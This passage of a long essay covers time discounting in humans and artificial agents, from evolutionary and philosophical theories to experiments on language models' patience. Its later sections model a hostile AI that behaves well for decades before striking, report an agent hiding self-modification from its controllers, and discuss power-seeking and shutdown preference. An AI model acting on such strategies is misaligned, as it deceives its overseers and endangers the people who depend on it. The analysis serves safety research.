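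The model predicts far more patience than people show. The human population barely grew over most of prehistory, and yearly mortality among hunter-gatherers runs from about 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) cites estimates of people's discount rates as high as 12% to 20% a year, and a review that Growiec and Prettner cite reports an average of about 33% in experiments. Subtracting a few percentage points for mortality from these rates would leave most of the impatience.

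*Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, traces discounting to heredity. Rogers considers a mother who can use something now or save it for her daughter, who will receive it when she reaches her mother's current age. The daughter carries only half of her mother's genes, so saving spreads those genes better only if it more than doubles the benefit. A generation lasts about 29 years, and doubling in that time takes growth of (ln 2)/28.9, or 2.4% a year. This is close to long-run interest rates, and to the 2% or 3% a year at which Americans in the telephone polls seemed to discount the future beyond the first few decades.

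The death rate has little effect on the discount rate in this model. Rogers compared a population with a life expectancy at birth of 20 years with one of about 80, and the discount rates were nearly the same. If a population stays the same size, a high death rate has to come with a high birth rate, and their effects almost cancel.

Ageing may matter more. Hanson's blog post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* describes Rogers's theory, and a reader replied that the theory assumes that people age. A mother saves for her daughter rather than for herself because she will be old by the time the savings pay off. If she did not age, she could save for herself, and she carries all of her own genes, while her daughter carries only half. The halving would disappear, and natural selection would give her little reason to discount beyond the chance of being killed in the meantime.

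A species that had never aged might therefore be much more patient than ours. But people who stopped ageing next year would still have preferences inherited from ancestors who grew old, and such preferences take many generations to change. If nobody died of old age and few children were born, these preferences might hardly change at all.

It is unclear how much of this to believe. In a comment that shares the original paper's title, *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, Robson and Szentes (2008) argue that the 2% prediction does not follow. A 20-year-old mother who saves for her newborn's twentieth birthday needs the benefit to double in 20 years, which takes 3.5% a year. A 30-year-old mother who saves for her newborn's thirtieth needs only 2.3%, so no single interest rate can suit them both. In the later model by Robson and colleagues, parents divide resources between their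 own survival and their children's, and sexual reproduction may even make them more patient, because it leads them to take better care of themselves.

The theories also differ on how discounting changes with age. Rogers predicts that young adults discount fastest. By his estimate, a 20-year-old woman should discount at 5.9% a year over the next five years but at only 0.7% by her late thirties. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* uses a different model, which implies rates that are probably U-shaped across age, and this is hard to reconcile with a peak in early adulthood. In the American polls, older people discounted more, though they were judging strangers' lives and Rogers's theory concerns benefits to oneself and one's family. Neither the theories nor the polls help much in predicting how patient a healthy 800-year-old would be.

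### Dangers that everyone shares

Ageing kills people one at a time, while a famine or epidemic can kill much of a population at once. Robson and Samuelson found that natural selection responds differently to shared dangers than to individual ones. Suppose every adult has two children and then dies, and on average half of the children survive. If each child's survival is independent of the others', the population stays the same size. Now suppose that three quarters survive in a good generation and one quarter in a bad one. A good generation multiplies the population by 1.5 and a bad one by 0.5, so one of each leaves it at 75% of its original size, although average survival is still one half.

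They show that when such disasters strike all ages equally, selection favours a discount rate higher than average mortality plus growth. For example, rare collapses might interrupt long periods of growth, keeping average growth near zero over thousands of years. Because the collapses hit patient and impatient families alike, the families' relative success depends on how fast they grow between collapses, when having children early is an advantage. This may explain part of the gap between people's discount rates and their mortality.

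Shared dangers would remain if people stopped ageing, and they would make up a larger share of each person's risk of death. Human extinction is the extreme case. Suppose a person has a chance m of dying each year from other causes, and humanity has a chance M of dying out. Growiec and Prettner find that a selfish person should discount at m + M, while someone who cares fully about her descendants, in a population of constant size, should discount at M alone. She can leave out m because her descendants can outlive her, but extinction would kill them too.

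If M included Stern's allowance of 0.1% a year for extinction, it would be larger than the 0.07% annual chance of death that an unageing person faces from everything else. An unageing person with no pure time preference would then have a horizon of about 590 years.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that if people come to believe extinction is more likely, they become more impatient, and so less willing to pay for measures whose benefits come later, including measures against extinction. They allow one exception, when people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk.

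A short calculation suggests that this exception is large. Suppose a society discounts at 1% a year for other reasons and values each year of survival equally. The discounted value of its future is then 1/(0.01 + M) years. The table shows how many discounted years each of two possible safety measures would add.

| Yearly extinction risk | Gain from cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points | Gain from removing the risk completely |
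|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.83 | 9 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 50 |

The paradox holds for a measure that cuts the risk by a small fixed amount, because such a cut is worth less when the total risk is high. A measure that removes the whole risk is worth more the higher that risk is. So whether bad news about extinction discourages prevention depends on how much of the danger people think they can remove.

### Weak imagination

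Some economists have blamed discounting on a failure to picture the future. Arthur Pigou thought that people's "telescopic faculty" was defective, and Frank Ramsey attributed pure time preference to weakness of imagination. The philosopher Harry Lloyd reviews the evidence in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021). People often expect a future pleasure or pain to feel less intense than the same event today, and they tend to think of their future selves somewhat as they think of other people.

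A cure for ageing would remove part of this problem. People may avoid picturing themselves at ninety because they dislike the thought of old age and death, and someone who did not age would have no frail old self to avoid picturing. But people also have trouble imagining which of many possible future selves they will become, and that would get harder with a longer life. A woman of thirty can roughly predict her life at fifty, but at 1,030 she might have a different language, profession and family. At thirty, she might care about that future self as little as she would about a stranger.

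Imagination is a weaker explanation of how people discount the lives of others. In a thought experiment that Lloyd calls Bunker, a woman can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill the 5,000 inhabitants of a town in five days, and the other will kill the 6,000 inhabitants of another town in seventy years. Many of the people he asked thought she should save the 5,000. He adds that little technological or social progress will happen in the meantime, so that the two towns are equally easy to picture, and many people still favour the nearer one. (His evidence is conversations, not a survey.)

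He also mentions two studies that compared how people discount their own rewards with how they discount public benefits. In one, people who were more patient about their own rewards were less patient about public policy, and in the other there was no correlation. If these results hold, a cure for ageing could make people save more carefully without making them any less willing to approve an agent that will harm strangers in a thousand years.

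### Incentives, and the prospect of patient competitors

Without ageing, some bad incentives would weaken, but others would remain. Hanson complained that someone can write a fifty-year plan and retire before it fails. If planners did not age, the author of a failed plan would still be around in fifty years, perhaps in the same job, and her employer could hold her to account. But elections would still come every few years, and an unageing politician who wanted to win the next one would have the same reason as a mortal one to put off the costs.

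Organisations provide a partial test of what agelessness does by itself. Firms, nations and religions have no fixed lifespan. If death were the main obstacle to long views, they ought to be patient already. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson observes that returns on investment have long been higher than economic growth, so a patient organisation could buy influence over the future cheaply by saving. Few do. He offers three possible explanations:

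- genes still control how far ahead human cultures look
- people are so bad at long-range plans, and so likely to steal or waste what others have saved, that organisations have learned not to rely on them
- cultures have not yet found a general way to plan for the long term, though they manage it in a few areas, such as winning converts and teaching the young.

He leans towards the third. The test is only partial because mortals run all of these organisations, and many of the organisations die young.

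Hanson expects humanity to overcome its short-sightedness eventually. *Long Views Are Coming* traces how planning horizons have lengthened. Predators and prey evolved brains that could plan part of a chase, and human foragers did not look much further ahead. Farmers had to learn to save grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Organisations today can carry out modest plans over a few years, and Hanson thinks competition will lengthen those plans.

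Compound growth gives a reason to expect this. Suppose two funds both earn 4% a year, and one spends 3% of its wealth each year while the other spends 1%. After a century the patient fund is about seven times as large as the other, and after five centuries about 22,000 times. (This assumes that nobody taxes, steals or bombs the difference away, which over five centuries is a lot to assume.)

Hanson would welcome the change because he thinks short-sighted actors are putting a vast future at risk, for example by tolerating dangers that could end civilisation. Once the dominant actors care about the long run, they may fight over which future to have, but they will not neglect it. He also likes that nobody has to coordinate. Each nation, firm or family gains by learning to plan further ahead, so he calls this a "race to the top".

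He is less sure that longer lives would speed this up. He says that even immortals can favour the short run, which fits the p + m formula. He also suggests giving long-term choices to slow-running emulations of human brains. A century would seem shorter to them, so they should naturally take a longer view.

Hanson's argument is weakest where it infers a good outcome from a long view. Competition rewards actors for lasting and growing, whatever they want the future to contain. Hanson himself argues in *Long Views Are Competitive* that looking further ahead leaves less room for other aims. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and meals and betray her friends, but if she cares about the next decade, she has to hold down a job and keep her friends. A nation that wants to prosper for a century has to keep up with its rivals. An actor shaped by competition could therefore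 be very patient and have little interest in anyone's welfare.

### Is discounting a mistake?

Some of these reasons for discounting are plainly sensible. For example, a selfish person who may die before a reward arrives should value it less. The dispute is over pure time preference, especially whether it is acceptable when other people's lives are at stake.

Most philosophers think that a harm does not matter less just because it happens later. Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen are among the best-known defenders of this view. One of their arguments compares time with space. A stranger's death does not matter less because it happens a thousand miles away, and it is hard to see why a thousand years should be different. The philosopher Simon Caney adds that, unlike need or desert, a person's date of birth cannot justify helping them before someone else.

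According to Lloyd, Cowen argues that anyone who gives future people the same weight as present people should care a great deal about economic growth, because its benefits build up over generations. On this view, a large welfare state is also harder to defend if it slows growth.

Lloyd defends the minority view that nearness in time strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. He starts from the common reaction to Bunker, which is to prefer saving 5,000 people now to saving 6,000 in seventy years. However, that preference supports very little discounting, because it requires a rate of only about 0.26% a year, far below what most surveys find.

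Lloyd compares nearness in time to friendship or shared nationality, which many philosophers think create special obligations. The woman in the bunker and the people in the nearer town can still affect nearly all the same events, while the people threatened in seventy years will by then be unable to change anything that happened in between. He thinks the woman and her near contemporaries therefore share a moral burden, which strengthens their duties to one another. The theory also explains why distance in space doesn't matter in the same way, because two people who need saving at the same moment share this burden with their rescuer to the same degree, wherever they are.

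Lloyd's proposal is ingenious, but it is not obvious why being able to affect the same events should create a duty. Friends have usually done something for each other, while the woman in the bunker has never met anyone in either town. Lloyd also admits he does not yet know how to define the amount of overlap, since space and time may have no limits.

Even so, he rejects exponential discounting, because at any constant rate, saving one person today eventually outweighs saving a billion people in the future. At 0.26% a year, this happens after about 8,000 years. He finds this unacceptable however distant the date. In his view, the weight of a future life may fall but must level off above zero, because everyone has a general duty to save lives that does not depend on any special relationship. A hyperbolic curve also fails this requirement because it keeps falling toward zero, though with k =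 0.05 it would take 20 billion years to reach one in a billion.

Such a floor leads to time inconsistency. Suppose the weight of a life starts at 1, falls quickly and settles at 0.1. A planner must choose between saving 100 people in 500 years and 150 people in 550 years. She gives each life in both groups a weight of about 0.1, so she chooses the 150. After 500 years, the 100 are in immediate danger and count fully, so she now ought to save them instead.

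Lloyd replies that ordinary duties can also change in this way. He imagines a man who sets up a charity while married to an archaeologist, knowing that he will later be widowed and marry a cancer researcher. The man has a reason now to commit the money permanently to a museum of his first wife's discoveries, but he knows he will later have a strong reason to spend it on cancer research. Mortals rarely live long enough for their reasons about events centuries away to reverse like this. An unageing planner would face such reversals repeatedly, and would have to decide each time whether to keep to the original plan.

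The judge might be helping to harm the victims, not just failing to save them. Cowen and Parfit, among others, insist on separating the two. Lloyd leaves open whether people may discount harms they cause at the same rate as harms they fail to prevent. Someone who gives power to an agent that later kills people has done more than stand by, so even a sound argument for discounting rescues might not apply to the judge's decision.

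Lloyd does not say how high the floor should be, though it almost entirely determines how much weight a disaster a million years away would get. If the floor were one-thousandth, a million deaths would count as at least a thousand deaths today, however late they came. Someone who followed Lloyd could give such a disaster much less weight than Parfit and Cowen would, but could not ignore it.

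## What sets the time horizon of an artificial agent

Evolution, ageing and institutions all affect how far ahead people look. An artificial agent has no ancestors and no natural lifespan, so either its designers choose its horizon or its training produces one that nobody chose. That horizon could be ten minutes or ten thousand years, regardless of how long the agent is likely to last.

### Choosing a horizon by hand

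In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003) describes AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly. It acts in steps, receives a reward after each step, and always picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The mathematics fixes almost everything about the agent except its time horizon, which Hutter regards as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

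The simplest option is a fixed lifetime, in which the agent counts every reward equally up to some step m and ignores everything after it. This is correct if the designers know when they will switch the agent off. Hutter objects that they usually don't know this, because how long people keep running an agent depends on how well it works. A fixed lifetime also makes the agent more short-sighted as it gets older, and at its last step it has no reason to care what happens afterward.

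Designers can instead use a constant discount factor γ, a number slightly below one. A reward t steps away gets the weight γ^t, which is exponential discounting. The effective horizon is about 1/(1 - γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99. With that value, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight and the first 500 carry 99.3%. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its value.

If the discount factor γ equals the agent's chance of surviving each step, its horizon matches its life expectancy. But designers can choose a different value. If they choose 0.99 for an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of being destroyed at each step, the agent has a life expectancy of a million steps but a horizon of only 99.99. Making it a thousand times more durable would add less than a hundredth of a step to its horizon.

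The duration of a 100-step horizon also depends on the length of each step. It is less than two minutes if the agent acts every second, and a century if it acts once a year. An agent that acts once a day would need a γ of about 0.9999999973 to have a million-year horizon. Each extra nine in γ multiplies the horizon by ten, so a small change from 0.99 to 0.999 can take such an agent from planning months ahead to years ahead.

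Hutter objects that γ replaces one arbitrary number with another. He therefore considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age. Each step gets a weight of 1/n^α, where n is the number of steps since the agent started and α is slightly more than one. An agent that has run for 20 years gives its 40th year about half the weight of the present, and an agent that has run for 1,000 years gives its 2,000th year about half. He remarks that people are somewhat like this, since they rarely plan ahead for much longer than they have already lived.

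This rule needs no fixed time scale, and Hutter thinks it might meet every practical need. But he dislikes building any limit on foresight into a general theory of intelligence. He prefers to weight each time step by 2^(-K), where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the step's number. The horizon then grows faster than any computable function.

An agent would be harder to judge if its time horizon grew as it aged. If the judge watched it for its first eighty years, she would see it plan decades ahead. By its ten-thousandth year it would be planning millennia ahead, and she could infer little about those plans from what she had seen.

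### Why not count everything?

An immortal agent could, in principle, give every future reward its full weight. Hutter shows what can go wrong. Suppose an agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday, and only holidays bring any reward. If it will live for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. If it will live for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer it lives, the later it should stop working. With an infinite life, one more day of work always buys a longer holiday, so it never takes one and its total reward is zero. (Hutter heads this passage "Immortal agents are lazy", which is an odd description of an agent that never stops working.)

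Maximising the average reward per step doesn't solve the problem, because no finite number of steps can change an average over infinitely many steps. An agent could waste its first million years without lowering its average.

Hutter is unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. Any simple and sufficiently large horizon may work, such as 2^(2^16) steps, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. Or the choice may turn out to be a central problem for every AI system that plans.

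### Counting from now or from the start

Some discount rules lead an agent to abandon its own plans even when its horizon seems reasonable, as the hyperbolic judge did when she cancelled her safeguard. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of an agent that discounts hyperbolically, weighting money t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday the agent learns that it will have to choose between 16 units of money on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday.

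| Day of judgement | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | 30 on Wednesday |
| Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | 16 on Tuesday |

On Monday, the agent gives a sum received on Tuesday 1.5 times the weight of the same sum received on Wednesday. On Tuesday, it gives the earlier sum twice the weight. If the Wednesday sum is between 1.5 and 2 times the Tuesday sum, the agent will therefore choose the later sum on Monday and switch to the earlier one on Tuesday. Under a constant discount factor, the ratio between the two weights stays the same, so the agent doesn't change its choice.

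Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, work out exactly which rules avoid such reversals for an agent that may be immortal. They let the weights depend on the agent's age. Write d(a, t) for the weight that an agent of age a gives to a reward at time t. Its plans stay consistent in every possible environment if and only if, for each age a, there is a constant c(a) such that

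d(a, t) = c(a) × d(1, t) for every time t from a onwards.

As the agent ages, it may scale its remaining weights up or down, but only all by the same factor. The proof is much like the Tuesday example. If the ratio between the weights on two dates ever changed, someone could offer the agent a choice between a reward on one date and a reward on the other, with the amounts set so that it would later change its choice.

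If an agent applies the same discount curve at every age, counting from the present, only a constant discount factor satisfies this condition. If the weights are attached to dates instead, any curve satisfies it.

| Discount rule | Consistent? |
|---|---|
| Every step before a fixed date counts equally | Yes |
| The next H steps count equally | No |
| Constant discount factor | Yes |
| 1/(1 + kt), with t counted from now | No |
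| 1/n^α, with n counted from the agent's start | Yes |

The curves in the last two rows have nearly the same shape, but only Hutter's growing horizon is consistent, because time is measured from the agent's start. In hyperbolic discounting, it is measured from the present.

Time inconsistency can greatly reduce the reward an agent collects. Lattimore and Hutter imagine an agent that can collect a single reward whenever it likes, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one always sees a slightly better reward one step away, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would collect about 0.9 at the ninth or tenth step, which it values equally. Many game-playing programs also look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter write that serious trouble seems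 rare in practice, presumably because few games have rewards like these.

They also prove that slight inconsistencies, such as rounding errors, do little harm as long as the total change in the weights is small. Over a long career, though, small changes can add up to a large one. In their worst case, an agent cares equally about every step before a deadline except the present one, so it keeps putting off its reward. With a thousand steps and a total weight of about one, its weights change by only 0.001 from one step to the next, yet it loses nearly all the reward it could have earned.

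### Plans that a later self will not keep

An agent that knows it is inconsistent can treat its later selves as other players in a game. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and choose at the next step between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3 a step later. Today it gives rewards at the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. At the next step, it will give the remaining two steps weights of 3 and 1.

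| Sequence of rewards | Value today | Value of the remaining rewards at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | none left |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

Today the agent likes the last sequence best. But if it starts on that sequence, its later self will take the 3 at once, and today's self values that outcome at only 5. The agent should therefore take the 4.

Lattimore and Hutter prove, under fairly mild conditions, that there is always at least one plan that no later self has a reason to abandon. There may be several. In the waiting game, "collect at odd steps" and "collect at even steps" are both stable for the agent that looks two steps ahead, with rewards of 1/2 and 2/3 respectively. The agent must also know exactly how its weights will change. Lattimore and Hutter advise using consistent weights from the start to avoid the problem.

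Miller and Yampolskiy doubt that an advanced AI would discount the future in a way that keeps its preferences consistent over time. If its preferences emerge unpredictably from its code, they think it will almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. If it gets its preferences from people, it may inherit their inconsistency. Being more rational would not necessarily help. Economists call an agent rational if its preferences at a given moment are complete and free of cycles and it acts on them. An agent can meet that standard every day and still disagree with what it wanted the day before.

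"Almost certainly" seems too strong. Most discount curves based on delay from the present are inconsistent over time, but any fixed weighting of dates is consistent, and training doesn't pick a rule at random. An agent that keeps abandoning its plans will probably do badly at long tasks, so training on long tasks may remove some of the inconsistency.

More importantly, they point out that an inconsistent AI has a reason to bind its later self. It could do so by changing its discount function from 1/(1 + t) to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the change. If the agent in the first example made this change on Monday, then on Tuesday it would weight the 16 by 1/2 and the 30 by 1/3, so it would wait as planned. The new rule attaches weights to dates, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires.

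An impatient agent that repaired its inconsistency in this way would also become very patient, which matters a great deal for safety. On the day of the change, the agent values tomorrow half as much as today. After six days, it values tomorrow 88% as much as today, and after 999 days, 99.9% as much. Tests run before the change would no longer show how the agent behaves.

Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an agent that could not rewrite its preferences might instead reduce its later self's intelligence or corrupt its information, so that the later self would find it safer to follow the old plan. An agent that could rewrite its preferences might still delay doing so, perhaps because it did not want the people who control it to learn that it can modify itself. Relativity could also cause problems for an agent that survives by keeping copies far apart. Less time would have passed for a copy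 that returned from a very fast journey than for the original, so the two might want different things.

Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers who can choose an AI's preferences to choose consistent ones, because an inconsistent AI isn't even aligned with its own later self. Consistency makes an agent easier to predict, but it doesn't make its aims any better. (Some researchers would also limit the horizon itself as a safety measure.)

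### What language models choose

Developers don't normally specify how much a language model's advice should favour next year over the year after, so researchers have to infer this from the model's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued the same as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, money at that delay has a weight of one half. They fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these weights.

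The hyperbolic curve fitted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while the exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across the models Mazeika and colleagues compared, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit worsened as scores on a general knowledge test rose. They excluded from the main analysis any model whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the trend applies only to the more consistent models. They concluded that the larger models "place considerable weight on future value".

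That conclusion is too strong, because the shape of the curve shows that the discount rate falls with delay, but not how high the rate started.

The models may just have been repeating descriptions of people from their training data. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), one model's explanation for switching from a sooner payment to a later one of 20 cents refers to how humans value rewards and mentions hyperbolic discounting by name. The explanation may not describe what caused the choice, but it does show that the model had learned about this pattern and could have copied it.

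### Newer models, and how stable their answers are

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between money now and more money later. The answers imply a hyperbolic discount rate (k) of 0.0016 per day for Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.013 for people. At these rates, a reward loses half its value after 625 days for those two models and 77 days for people.

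Tests of two small Qwen3 models cast doubt on that patience. The researchers raised the later sum until the model switched to it. By this method, the smaller model's average k was 0.076, which made it far more impatient than the human figure. When they asked it to reason first, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. When told to play a heroin user, it refused $924 in 160 days but accepted $925, even though it gave almost the same argument for taking the money now in both cases.

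They also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years, often with a deadline for results. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the six-month option could pay in time, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 always chose it. With no deadline, they chose the ten-year option in 88% and 94% of cases, respectively. The time horizon of these models' choices therefore depended heavily on what the user asked for.

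Preferring the ten-year option requires only modest patience, since anyone who discounts at less than 17% a year should prefer $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months. Some models may have had no real preference. With no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first.

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found that wording had a similar effect. It asked five models how much money should compensate a user for a one-hour delay. Under one of three wordings, Mistral-Large-3 gave $25, the highest figure allowed, for all 193 countries. The models' answers also seemed to reflect lost earnings more than impatience. Average income explained over 80% of the differences between countries for two of the models, while a survey measure of national patience explained less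 than 30% for any of them.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models came closer to satisfying four basic axioms of rational choice when they reasoned before answering. But none of these axioms requires an agent to keep the same plan as time passes.

Someone with access to a model's internals can also change its patience directly. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) subtracted Qwen3-32B's average internal activity on short-term answers from its average on long-term answers. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference while the model advised a user whether to take money now or later. Without this adjustment, the model recommended waiting only if the later sum was at least 2.7 times the earlier one, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. The strongest adjustment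 towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.3, and the strongest towards the long term lowered it to 1.1. For a ten-year delay, the ratios under these two adjustments differed by a factor of more than 56.

Random adjustments of the same size had smaller effects and no consistent direction. However, the strongest adjustments were very large, and the difference may also capture other qualities of long-term answers, such as abstractness. Still, someone who measured this model's patience could not assume it would be the same later unless they knew that nobody had adjusted the model since.

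### From sixty months to a thousand years

Even perfectly stable answers about money over five years would be little evidence of how an agent would act over centuries. As with the surveys of people, any estimate for that longer period depends almost entirely on how one extends the curve. The hyperbolic curve fits better over sixty months, which is some evidence for it, but this can't show that the same curve continues for another 995 years.

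An agent's choices about money are also a poor guide to how it would weigh deaths, because money, unlike lives, can earn interest. A model that has learned about interest and inflation could give sensible financial advice without a settled view about people living in the year 3000.

Answering a question also differs from acting over time. A model that recommends a ten-year investment has not had to stick to a plan for ten years while its circumstances changed. The longest deadline Rios-Sialer and colleagues set was fifty years. None of these tests of money choices offered a payment more than ten years away, and ten years is a hundred-thousandth of a million-year career.

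## What a long horizon does to an agent's behaviour

An agent's horizon matters most when a plan requires a sacrifice now and brings its benefits late. For a hostile agent, the simplest such plan is to behave well and wait.

### Waiting for a better moment

Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* (2025), objects that most discussion of hostile AI is about a sudden attack. He doesn't rule that out, but he thinks a hostile AI with long-term goals might do better to wait. Such an AI is functionally immortal, so it may lose little by delaying for decades. Meanwhile, people come to depend on it because it is useful, and become less able to resist it. Its chance of success therefore rises with time, while good behaviour keeps the risk of exposure low.

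The argument applies only if an AI is hostile, and it gives no reason to think one would be. But it implies that thirty years of good service would be weak evidence that an agent was friendly rather than hostile and patient. If a hostile agent did wait, people would at least have more good years before any attack.

A simple model shows how long such an agent would wait. Suppose its chance of success after T years is 1 - e^(-aT), where a sets how fast the chance rises. Suppose also that success loses value at a rate d per year, partly because the agent discounts and partly because something may go wrong while it waits. The plan is then worth

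(1 - e^(-aT)) × e^(-dT).

This is highest when the gain from one more moment of waiting exactly offsets the loss, which happens at

T = ln(1 + a/d)/a.

The table gives the best delay for a = 0.05, an illustrative value at which the chance of success reaches one half after 14 years.

| Yearly loss d | Best delay in years | Chance of success at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 50% |
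| 0.01 | 36 | 83% |
| 0.001 | 79 | 98% |
| 0.000001 | 216 | 99.998% |

The wait grows only logarithmically with the agent's patience. Cutting d from 0.05 to 0.001 makes the agent fifty times as patient but lengthens the wait less than sixfold. Even an agent with a million-year horizon would move after little more than two centuries, because by then waiting longer would hardly improve its chances.

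Patience has a larger effect on the risk of failure, which falls from 50% to 2% between the second row and the fourth. Impatient hostile agents would often fail, which would warn people about the others, but very patient ones would rarely give such a warning. Their delay would also move the harm to a time that people give very little weight. The median American would give a death 79 years away roughly a twentieth of the weight of a death today, going by the telephone polls on saving lives.

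The best delay also depends on the agent's initial chance of success. Under the formula, the agent should move once its chance reaches a/(a + d). If it started with a 90% chance, an agent with d = 0.001 would wait 33 years, and one with d = 0.05 would move at once.

Governments face a similar choice when they have cracked an opponent's code or hold a new weapon, because using the advantage usually risks revealing it. In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asked when leaders should take that risk and when they should save the advantage for something more important. He concluded, among other things, that leaders may be too confident in predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. Their predictions could fail then if the opponent had been saving its surprises for that moment.

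Some formal work also suggests that a longer horizon makes agents more careful. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents that have a limited budget and need it to survive. With a short horizon they seek risk, and as the horizon grows they become neutral towards risk or avoid it. In one example, the agent stops choosing the risky action when its horizon grows from 100 steps to 200. A short horizon is therefore not automatically safe, because an agent that looks less far ahead than its owner may gamble with resources the owner will need later.

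### Rivals and replacement

Much of the discount rate d may come from the risk of losing the opportunity to act rather than from the agent's preferences. A rival AI might move first, people might discover the agent's aims, or its developers might replace it. An AI with no time preference but a 5% chance each year of losing its opportunity would wait the same 14 years as one that faced no such risk but discounted the future at 5% a year.

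If developers replaced their AI after two years on average, d would be at least 0.5. A hostile AI would then have to move within about two years, with at most a 9% chance of success, or give up the idea. Frequent replacement makes an attempt come sooner but makes it much more likely to fail. (It works only if the successor has different aims. An AI that expected its successor to carry on the same plan would lose little by being replaced.)

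People could also slow the growth of their dependence, which lowers a. With a = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the agent waits 18 years and has a 17% chance of success, down from 50%. With d = 0.001, it waits 240 years and still has a 91% chance. Slowing dependence therefore does a lot to defeat an agent under pressure to act, but mainly delays a very patient one.

All these figures are based on the assumption that waiting always improves the agent's chances. If people's defences improved faster than their dependence grew, the chance of success would peak and then fall, and the agent would gain nothing by waiting past the peak.

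### Whether patient agents seek power

The waiting agent is gaining power, and many researchers think agents with almost any goal would want to gain power too, an idea usually called instrumental convergence. Survival, money and information help with nearly everything, so an agent may seek them whatever it ultimately wants.

Seeking power takes time, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the agent's horizon. Suppose an agent can spend n years gathering resources and achieving nothing else, and then do twice as much good (by its own standards) every year as it otherwise would, for ever. This is worth doing if its annual discount rate is below (ln 2)/n. Ten years of preparation is worthwhile at any rate below 6.9%, and a hundred years only at a rate below 0.69%.

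The computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) explains and criticises. Roughly, they consider every way of assigning an agent's possible rewards to the states it could end up in. If one action keeps more futures open than another, it is best under at least as many of these assignments, at any discount rate.

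The discount rate can change how often an agent prefers shutdown. In one example, an agent can either enter a shutdown state and stay there, or enter a hallway and go on to one of three rooms, where it will stay. The rewards of all five states are random. An extremely impatient agent compares only the rewards of the two possible next states, so it prefers shutdown half the time. An extremely patient agent will spend nearly all its time in the final state, so it hardly cares about the hallway's reward. It prefers shutdown only if shutdown has a higher reward than all three rooms, which happens a quarter of the time. With 999 rooms, it would prefer shutdown one time in a thousand.

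Turner and colleagues also conjectured that agents that barely discount the future will tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. They did not prove this, and Thorstad argues that it doesn't follow, because keeping options open is different from taking over the world. People value money, but most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Disempowering humanity might even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

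He also suggests that engineers could get round the theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. By the same counting argument, most agents should prefer Dreamland to anything else. If that is right, the danger is easy to remove. But if a clever agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much alike, counting states was a poor way to predict its behaviour in the first place.

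His last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, whereas the theorem counts values it might have had. A person who would help an old lady across the street could in principle rob, blackmail or murder her. They have more bad options than good ones, but they don't help her by luck. In the same way, training might give an AI decent values even if most conceivable values are bad.

These objections weaken the theorem a good deal as a prediction about trained systems, but they are less reassuring about an agent whose values are unknown. The comparison with people who don't rob banks also relies on evidence from weak and mortal people, which may not apply to immortal agents if the argument about them is right.

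Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a narrower claim. He describes an agent's power as the range of outcomes it can make more or less likely. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a situation that offers everything another does and more, and it may accept some risk to reach that situation.

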